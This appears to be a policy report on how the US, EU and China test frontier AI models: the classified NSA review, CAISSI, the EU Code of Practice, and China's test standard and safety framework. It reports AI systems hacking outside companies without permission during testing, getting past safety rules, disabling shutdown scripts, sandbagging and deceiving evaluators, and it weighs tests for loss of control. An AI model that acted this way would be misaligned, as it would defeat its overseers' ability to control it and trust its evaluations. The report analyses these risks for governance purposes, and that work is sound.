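The agencies finished the framework by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The NSA has a key role and wants access to "all" models, but its deputy director did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

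Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested the framework under freedom-of-information law and then sued for it. The government sent 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them beyond the names of two White House technology officials who had joined the discussion. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still don't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

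In June, after someone found a way around the safety rules of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to limit both models to American citizens. The order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute from systems it was evaluating, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*. If the US made such limits routine, no other government could check an American model before release.

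The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, citing a sequence of events. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against the two Anthropic models. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

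These events are good evidence that a developer would find it risky to refuse a request, but weaker evidence about the framework itself, because they all happened before officials finished it. The think tank also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, if the only developer known to have lost its freedom to export is also in a public fight with the Pentagon, its competitors will probably take the government's test whether or not the law requires it.

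### From a safety institute to CAISSI

The order leaves NIST with a consulting role, although NIST has housed the government's main AI testing body since 2023. That body began under an executive order from President Joe Biden, and Jake Taylor helped to establish it. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) recalls that more than 200 organisations joined its consortium at launch and worked on child safety, biodefence and ways to trace synthetic images. He regrets that the testing team had neither the money nor the access to work inside the leading companies. The body did reach agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

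Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Lutnick said in a statement quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. About a year later, NIST also removed "safety" from the consortium's name and gave it new goals that include innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026).

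The current name, CAISSI, reflects an order of September 29, 2026, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name*), and some agencies still use the old term (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds, but a NIST document on "SI systems" covers the same AI models as before.

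Names are weak evidence of what an agency does, and its mandate is a better guide. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's work falls into several parts:

- It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. These tests focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
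- It assesses the capabilities of American and adversary systems, how widely people use foreign ones, and the state of international competition.
- It looks for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior".
- It helps to write guidelines and voluntary standards for security.
- It represents American interests abroad, opposes foreign regulation that it considers burdensome, and works with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

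The word "demonstrable" favours some risks over others. A tester can demonstrate that a model can find software flaws by having it find one. It is much harder to demonstrate that a model would sabotage its user's work when nobody was watching. The phrase "such as" leaves CAISI free to add risks, but an official who wanted to test for deception would have to argue that it belongs on the list.

The Congressional Research Service sees an "apparent shift" in federal policy, from AI safety under Biden to AI security under Trump. Its example of safety is making a system's aims fit human values, and its example of security is protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. The emphasis has changed, but less sharply than those names suggest, since biodefence was part of the work from the start and the government still tests models for skills that criminals could use. How a model behaves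 when no criminal is involved is no longer a priority.

CAISSI's independence is also uncertain. Reports in June said that White House officials had told it to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two of those officials about it. Gizmodo, summarising reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, said the centre would continue testing models internally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could give the testers more influence over decisions, but it would also put them closer to people with a political interest in the results.

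### American tests of Chinese models

According to NIST, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026. It later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, so CAISI could test them without the developers' permission, and the developers had no say over the method.

This arrangement makes some comparisons hard to interpret. Suppose a tester asks two models for help with a cyberattack. The American model runs on its developer's servers, behind filters that block dangerous requests, while the Chinese model runs on the tester's own computer without filters. The Chinese model will probably help more often. That result is useful to police worried about criminals who download models, because those criminals would also run the model without filters. But it doesn't show that the Chinese company trained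 its model less carefully. To find that out, the tester would have to remove the American model's filters or add equivalent ones to the Chinese model.

The effort testers put into each model can also favour one side. In the Network's joint exercises, teams that wrote better prompts got higher scores from the same model. An institute whose staff work with American models every day may know how to get the best results from them, and may unintentionally underestimate an unfamiliar rival.

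CAISI has an interest in the outcome because its mandate is both to judge foreign systems and to promote American standards. This doesn't make its findings wrong, and China's institutes have a similar interest in their own country's models. Open-weight models are the easiest for others to retest. If CAISI publishes its prompts, settings and transcripts, a laboratory in Seoul or Beijing can repeat the tests and show where it disagrees. Joint testing, such as the British and American assessment of Kimi K3, is another partial safeguard.

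The imbalance in publication is harder to defend. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared on NIST's site even though officials had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing. If those reports are right, people can read a US assessment of a Chinese model more easily than one covering the American models they are more likely to use.

The mandate also differs on misalignment between American and adversary systems. CAISI looks for covert behaviour specifically in adversaries' systems, where it suspects somebody planted it. But a model from any country could deceive its users because of an accident in training. The techniques for finding the two problems overlap, so CAISI could do much of the same work on American models if its mandate included it.

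### The argument over a secret test

Secrecy keeps test tasks from leaking, which can make scores too high or too low. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 30 of them leak, and the threshold for review is 50%. A model that can solve 40% of unseen tasks, but has memorised the answers to the leaked ones, will score about 58% and look more dangerous than it is. A model that can solve 60% will score about 42% if its developer has trained it to fail the leaked tasks. The second error is worse because a dangerous model goes unreviewed. NIST lists the effect of publishing benchmarks on later testing among its open questions about AI measurement.

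A second reason is that publishing realistic tasks can be dangerous. According to Security Affairs, Senator Mark Warner said in June that the general who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command had told him Mythos penetrated nearly all of their classified systems within hours. A benchmark based on such systems would give attackers a list of weaknesses. Even a general description of the tasks might reveal what the NSA can and can't defend.

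Neither reason requires the government to hide the whole method. An examination board keeps its questions secret but publishes the syllabus and the marking rules. Similarly, the NSA could publish the kinds of attack it tests, the number of attempts, the token budget and how it decides whether an attack has succeeded. Publishing the exact threshold is riskier, because a developer who knew it could aim to score just below it.

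Outsiders need these details to find mistakes. The teams in the Network's pilot caught their scoring error only because they compared their code. The NSA could make a similar mistake with a new cyber benchmark, and very few people would be able to notice.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order divides authority slightly more than this suggests, because three agencies build the benchmark together and the director has to consult others. But the people consulted have no veto, and everyone involved works for the same president.

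The federation proposes that the Defense Department bring in outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their staff already work on classified projects and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision. The proposal would lengthen a review that lasts at most 30 days, though the federation thinks the delay is manageable. Because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, already pays these centres, they are less independent of the government than of companies, and are better suited to catching technical errors than to resisting political pressure.

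The Center for American Progress worries mainly about political pressure. It points out that, without public criteria for trusted partners, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened. The federation's second proposal, that NIST publish criteria for choosing partners, would make such favouritism easier to detect without revealing any test items.

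Taylor goes further and wants CAISSI to publish a tier of evaluations alongside the classified ones. He answers the objection that this would help adversaries by saying that cryptographers settled the question long ago. The algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and experts trust them because many people have tried to break them. The comparison supports publishing test methods but not test questions. A good encryption algorithm can be public because its security depends on a separate secret key, but test questions have no such protection and lose much of their value once a model has trained on them.

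### The tests NIST runs in the open

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme combines public rules with private questions. It is launching a "sequestered" testbed, which will grade models in selected areas using data withheld from their developers, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, and researchers can still discuss whether NIST chose sensible subjects. The main limitation is that the questions gradually become less secret if NIST uses them too often, since each result gives developers a hint about what they contain.

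NIST also writes guidance for other testers. The Network relies on its draft on automated benchmarks, and in November NIST released a draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST SP 2400-801, 2026), which is open for comment until February 22, 2027. The two studies of biology novices reached very different results, and a common method for choosing tasks and comparison groups would help a government decide which kind of result to act on.

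An uplift study can't detect misalignment, and misalignment could distort its result. If a model deliberately gave novices poor advice, they would do no better than people without it, and the researchers might conclude that the model lacked the knowledge to do harm.

These open documents are voluntary, but federal purchasing could give them more weight. CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI through a federal platform called USAi. Taylor suggests that agencies require suppliers to show results from public tests. He cites FIPS 140, a federal standard for cryptographic products that NIST has used for validation since 1995, as proof that government demand can create a market for tested products. A software company that has to pass a test to sell to the federal government would have little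 reason to run a different one for other customers.

### Where misalignment appears

Nothing public about the classified benchmark suggests that it measures deception, sabotage or any other propensity. The order concerns cyber capability, so its threshold would cover a model that is very good at hacking and always obeys, but not a weaker model that lies constantly. This gap is notable because that summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their systems had hacked outside companies during testing, as Taylor recounts. High capability made the break-ins possible, but it doesn't explain why the systems attacked targets without permission.

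Federal documents deal with such behaviour mostly after it has happened. A November report described in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". It draws on a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST plans to explore new resources to help developers prepare for incidents, and CAISSI has since published practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation. A company that follows these practices may contain a rogue agent sooner, but it still won't know how likely its next model is to go rogue.

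A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. This is close to requiring alignment before a system is used. The requirement applies to the government's own systems, and agencies still need tests to determine whether a system has these four properties.

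State law addresses the danger of losing control of AI models more directly. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines to include a model evading the control of its developer or user. The framework must also address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight, so it covers internal systems that the federal review may miss. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to report publicly on safety.

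These laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump signed an order intended to override or penalise state AI rules that the administration considers burdensome, and the law firm DWT (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete steps. Even if SB 53 survives, it leaves the choice of test to the developer. Under the law, companies are asked to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. For now, a company that wants to measure whether its model would escape control has to design the test itself, because the ISO series doesn't mention the problem, the Network guidance excludes propensity evaluations, and the company can't read the federal benchmark.

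## The European Union: a legal duty to test for listed risks

European law addresses misalignment more directly. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them for serious risks. The official code for meeting that requirement lists four risks that developers must always assess, including loss of control. Neither document contains an actual test, so whoever writes one will have a lot of influence over how these risks are assessed.

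### Which models the duty covers

The duty applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task. Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that only the most advanced models have. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

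The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety rules assumed that the duty would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Their statement, which opens the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the rules, *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to update the threshold.

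Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. Standardised protocols barely exist for tendencies such as deception, so the Act also provides for a code of practice. Independent experts spent nine months writing the code, with several rounds of comments from companies and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk, as the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.

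### What a company gains by signing

Developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. The European Commission (2025) says that developers can rely on the safety chapter to meet their systemic-risk duties, so a signatory knows in advance what the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, will look for. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

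Signing the Code doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity, which would put the burden on the Commission to show that the company had broken the law. Only a harmonised standard can create that presumption, and the Act lets developers rely on the Code until such a standard exists for their models. The Code is legally a stopgap, but it may be hard to replace, because companies will have built their reports and testing teams around it, and the people who draft the standard will probably start from its text.

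The signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the original list. Meta and the Chinese companies must still comply with Article 55 if they offer a covered model in the EU.

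### The four listed risks

Every signatory to the safety chapter has to assess four "specified systemic risks":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the risk of enabling attacks or accidents of these kinds, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to develop or acquire weapons.
- **Loss of control:** the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
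- **Cyber offence:** the risk of enabling sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the risk of enabling someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Loss of control is the only one of the four risks that mainly concerns a model's own behaviour rather than what people do with it. Under the definition, it may result from a model's misalignment with human intent or values, deception, power-seeking, or resistance to having its goals changed. Other possible causes are a model's ability to reason about, copy or improve itself, or to build other AI systems without human direction. California's SB 53 also covers models that evade their developers' control, but the Code goes further by setting rules for the tests.

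The four risks are a minimum. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power.

A separate list covers propensities that might give rise to these risks. It begins with misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values. The other entries are:

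- using capabilities harmfully, for instance to manipulate or deceive
- making up information or hiding its sources
- discriminatory bias
- unreliable performance
- "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have
- harmful resistance to changes in its goals, or power-seeking
- colluding with other AI systems
- failing to coordinate with other AI systems, or coming into conflict with them

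The Code names misalignment more directly than any other widely used method described so far, but it leaves room for a developer to consider a propensity without measuring it. Model evaluations must assess "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" (affordances are things such as access to tools), and the "and/or" means that a capability test may be enough. The thresholds also favour capabilities, because a signatory must define tiers for each of the four risks in terms of what a model can do, while including propensities is optional.

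A developer might define its loss-of-control tiers by how well a model can copy itself to another computer and keep running there unnoticed. A model that can't do this would stay in a low tier even if it regularly lies about failed tasks. This ranking of catastrophic risks is defensible only until models can copy themselves this way.

The exemption from outside evaluation has a similar weakness. A signatory doesn't need one if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that already passed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on capability benchmarks, apart from minor gains, and have no known differences in its propensities that would materially raise the risk. A developer that has never measured how often either model deceives people won't know of any difference in that propensity. The Code requires a safety margin for such gaps in knowledge, but the developer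 decides how wide to make it.

### How the tests have to be run

An appendix to the chapter sets out three qualities that every full evaluation needs.

Internal validity means the result is accurate for the situation the developer tested. The Code suggests using large enough samples, repeating runs, keeping test questions out of the training data, and closely reading what the model did. Singapore's faulty first score in the Network's mathematics pilot lacked internal validity.

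External validity means a test result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer can support this by using varied test environments and recording how they differ from the real world. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer might make this possible by giving its evaluation code to the AI Office or letting an independent team repeat the work.

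External validity is the hardest of these to achieve in a test for misalignment. A sabotage test with thousands of runs and complete code could still give a misleading result if the model recognised the simulation and behaved well because of it. The Code's definition of deception covers the related problem of sandbagging. Developers have to use elicitation methods that minimise this danger, but the Code can't specify which methods work, because researchers don't yet know.

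The rules on elicitation are more concrete for misuse. A developer has to put at least as much effort into drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in its own risk scenarios could. If those attackers could afford a run of 50 million tokens, which the UK's AI Security Institute priced at around $10, the developer would struggle to justify a test limit of 2 million. The test setup also has to match how the developer expects people to use the model, including any tools the model will have. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these rules with what eight developers report and notes examples of cyber tests with flexible token limits.

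Signatories need independent outside evaluators as well as their own teams. These evaluators must not depend financially on the developer or take instructions from it about their conclusions. Where appropriate, they get access to the model's internal workings, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safety restrictions. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is close to the maximum length of the American government's review. A developer may go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for instance after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The European Commission has held a workshop on who should count as qualified and independent, and reported on it in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

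Before releasing a model in the EU, the signatory sends the AI Office a report with all the relevant results, an account of how it ran and scored the tests, and at least five randomly chosen samples from each test. The signatory publishes only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Keeping the full report confidential protects sensitive test items, but a tester in Nairobi or Seoul can't easily copy a good method from it.

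### Harmonised standards for high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which companies and public bodies use for sensitive purposes such as choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or controlling borders. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, also counts as high-risk. The rules cover risk management, data, records, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Whether they apply depends on a system's purpose, so a simple program that ranks job applications may be high-risk even though it poses no systemic risk.

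Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the technical standards for these rules through a joint committee, JTC 21. They often adopt ISO and IEC standards, but the committee is also writing new ones. This is partly because the Act is meant to protect the public, while ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage its own risks.

Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, regulators have to presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. The standard can also spare a company an outside assessment. For example, a company that makes a facial recognition system can assess the system itself if it has applied the harmonised standards in full, but otherwise it has to pay an outside body to assess it. Companies therefore have a strong reason to use the standard even if they prefer another test.

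The committee is late. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the first draft to reach public consultation, on quality management, did so only in October of that year. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, so companies might have had to comply without the standards meant to help them. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the resulting amendment, the AI Omnibus, set new dates. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) gives the current timetable.

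| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems that stand alone |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The delay gives JTC 21 time to finish the standards, but it also leaves high-risk systems without binding tests for longer. The requirements behind these standards don't mention deception or sabotage, so a recruitment tool could pass every accuracy test and still run on a model that misreports its own work.

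Some defaults in this part of the law will be compulsory. The Commission is preparing a template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that certain users of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that these users will have to use the template once it is final.

### Who supplies the missing tests

The Code lists the risks a developer must test for and sets a standard of quality, but leaves the developer to find or invent the tests. It also requires "state of the art" modelling of how each risk could lead to harm. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident by combining the probabilities of the smaller failures that could lead to it. Jackson and colleagues point out that this works only if engineers can identify in advance the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for a language model that people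 use for almost anything.

The AI Office is buying some of the missing expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, including modelling risks and developing evaluation tools. Four of the six lots match the Code's specified risks, one covers broader harms to society, and one is for software to evaluate agents. If the office uses a contractor's loss-of-control test to check developers' claims, developers will have good reason to run it first. A small research group could then set the European default, with far less public debate than the Code received.

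Research organisations also offer advice without a contract. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices, from test design to documentation, that could support the Code's three qualities. It draws them from fields such as statistics, psychology and biology. Some of the suggestions apply to many kinds of test, but the more specific ones concern benchmarks and human uplift studies. The suggestions would help a developer who already had a test for deception to run it well. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has written a sample safety framework organised around the four risks, so companies don't have to write their own from scratch.

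For many other risks, commercial auditors set the thresholds. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the auditing firm Eticas, count at least 74 AI risk taxonomies and say that almost all of them only name risks. Their own method converts test results into severity grades. A model gets the worst grade for repeating personal data from a conversation if its disclosure rate is 60% or more, but the threshold drops to 30% for personal data memorised in training, because the user had no way of knowing the data were there. The stricter limit makes sense, but neither figure comes from the AI Act, and Eticas keeps most of its other thresholds private.

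Developers still do most of this work for the largest models. Under the Code they write the risk scenarios, choose the tests, define the tiers and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They know their models best and can change a test quickly when it stops working. They also lose money if they find that a model isn't safe to release. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argues that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations, including evaluation results.

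### Whether European methods will spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the global influence of EU rules the "Brussels effect". A company that wants to sell in the EU has to follow EU rules, and if making one version of its product is cheaper than making two, it follows them everywhere. Other governments may later copy the rules, sometimes at the urging of companies that already comply.

Model testing seems well suited to the first step. A developer normally trains one main model for the whole world, so the results of a sabotage test run for the EU apply equally to the version Americans use. Most of the leading American developers signed the Code. It has also become a yardstick for companies that didn't. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practice of eight developers, three of them Chinese, with the Code's rules on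 outside evaluation.

But companies can divide their markets more easily than this argument suggests. A developer can release a model in the United States first and do the European assessment later, or not release it in Europe at all. In 2024 Meta excluded people and companies based in the EU from its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. Companies can also limit what they promise, as xAI did by signing only one chapter.

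The American government opposes the idea outright, and NIST's AI testing centre has a mandate to resist foreign rules that it considers burdensome. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has acknowledged Washington's opposition but promised to keep seeking an international agreement. The EU supports a proposal by Finland and Norway, which 20 other countries have signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU renewed its push for global rules after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Even if these efforts succeed, an agreement to monitor AI wouldn't commit anyone to the Code's evaluation rules.

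The Code's four risk categories are likely to spread more widely than any European method of testing for them. A company can easily organise its safety reports around the same risks in every country, and the Code lets it keep using its existing tests.

### Enforcement in December 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

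The first real dispute concerns loss of control. It arose from tests over the summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three other organisations. In September, a Commission spokesperson warned that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission wants to know, among other things, how many incidents there were and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

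As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings against both companies could begin in December or January.

The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers say this includes testing a model before release. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could get around this by treating the incidents as evidence that the companies failed to assess risks properly during their internal research. The Code commits signatories to assessing risks throughout a model's development, but it is voluntary and probably can't extend the reach of the law. If the lawyers are right, the EU's legal duty to test for loss of control doesn't apply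 before release, which is when models have most clearly escaped control.

The AI Office's evaluation unit also had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while the Code's lead drafters had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit. A team of 36 could repeat a few important tests, but for most models it will have to rely on the tests developers chose and the results they reported.

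## China: national test suites and their promotion abroad

Chinese regulators have specified much of what the EU left open. Their main standard for generative AI sets how many test questions a company needs and what share of the answers must be acceptable. But the standard's list of risks doesn't include loss of control or deception, which appear in a separate, voluntary framework.

Both documents come from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). It drew up the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC maintains its influence over AI policy partly through this committee.

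### What a chatbot has to pass

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 41 organisations that drafted it. They include leading Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, which are now tested under the standard, as well as several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. None of the 41 is a foreign company.

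The "T" in the name marks a recommended standard, so compliance is formally voluntary, but in practice it is hard to avoid. Its purpose is to support the registration of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, a category that covers most public chatbots. Under rules from 2023, the provider of such a service must assess its safety and register with the CAC before launch. The provider applies through the CAC's provincial office, which can run its own tests. A provider that preferred another method would have to persuade these officials that it was good enough, much as a European company must if it does not follow a harmonised standard.

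The provider tests for 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information.
- Nine are types of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender, age or health.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets.
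- Seven concern the rights of other people, including their privacy, reputation and health.
- Two apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information. They are seriously inaccurate content and content that is too unreliable to help the user.

The provider writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with 50 or more for each risk in the first two groups and 20 or more for each of the others, and must update it every month. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not. The assessment then uses samples of these questions.

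| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
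| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The people who proposed Part 8 of the ISO series on testing ruled out fixing quantities like these. The Chinese numbers make it harder for a provider to pass with a test of only twenty questions, but they don't make two companies' scores comparable, because one company may write 2,000 subtle questions and another 2,000 obvious ones. Official tests could reduce this problem if they used the same questions for every service.

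With a single pass mark, a model can also pass despite failing every question on some risks. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the minimum of 50 on one risk is 2.5% of the total, so a model could answer every question on four such risks badly and still score 90% if it answered the rest perfectly. If TC260 added deception to the list with 20 questions, a model that failed all of them would lose one percentage point, so the addition would do little without a separate pass mark.

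The refusal tests are relevant to alignment because they are a simple propensity evaluation with numerical limits, which the Network's 2026 guidance doesn't offer. The second set of questions prevents a model from passing by refusing anything sensitive. It has to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes, so a provider can't block those subjects entirely.

But the assessor only judges the content of the model's replies to questions, which would not show whether an agent had quietly sabotaged a long task. The standard also defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public, so, like the American review, it does not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

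### Where loss of control appears

TC260 released its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has updated it every September since. Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, refined the classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It already included a principle about preventing loss of control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes Version 2.0 as a comprehensive statement of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks.

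Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026 and is much more specific. The section on model flaws in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes systems that take permissions or outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, actively deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions. A box cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately performed worse after discovering that they were in a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. The committee warns that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety evaluations.

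This list is close to the four kinds of misaligned behaviour described at the start and at least as direct as the EU's, but it has less legal force. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng explains that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory, though regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. The framework therefore does not require tests for deception or loss of control, and neither is among the 31 risks that providers test for under GB/T 45654.

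Officials acknowledge that testing is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, said that China urgently needs routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails, according to the state broadcaster 央广网's report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Another researcher described a plan to combine companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Such a system could include a test for deception, but the gaps Wang named mostly concern attackers and content rather than what a model does without being told to.

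TC260 has also issued narrower documents. On 1 July 2026 it published security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use AI agents, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. Earlier guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research firm Concordia AI.

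Chinese opinion on how urgent the problem is seems to be changing. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, the newsletter was reporting that the country's AI regulator had flagged the risk, shortly before Framework 3.0 appeared. Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors frontier risks, and in August AI Safety in China reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold. Official interest and some of the measuring tools are therefore in place, and a mandatory test could follow. TC260 took about a year to turn a technical document on generative AI, published in February 2024, into a finished national standard.

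### The industry ministry's benchmark

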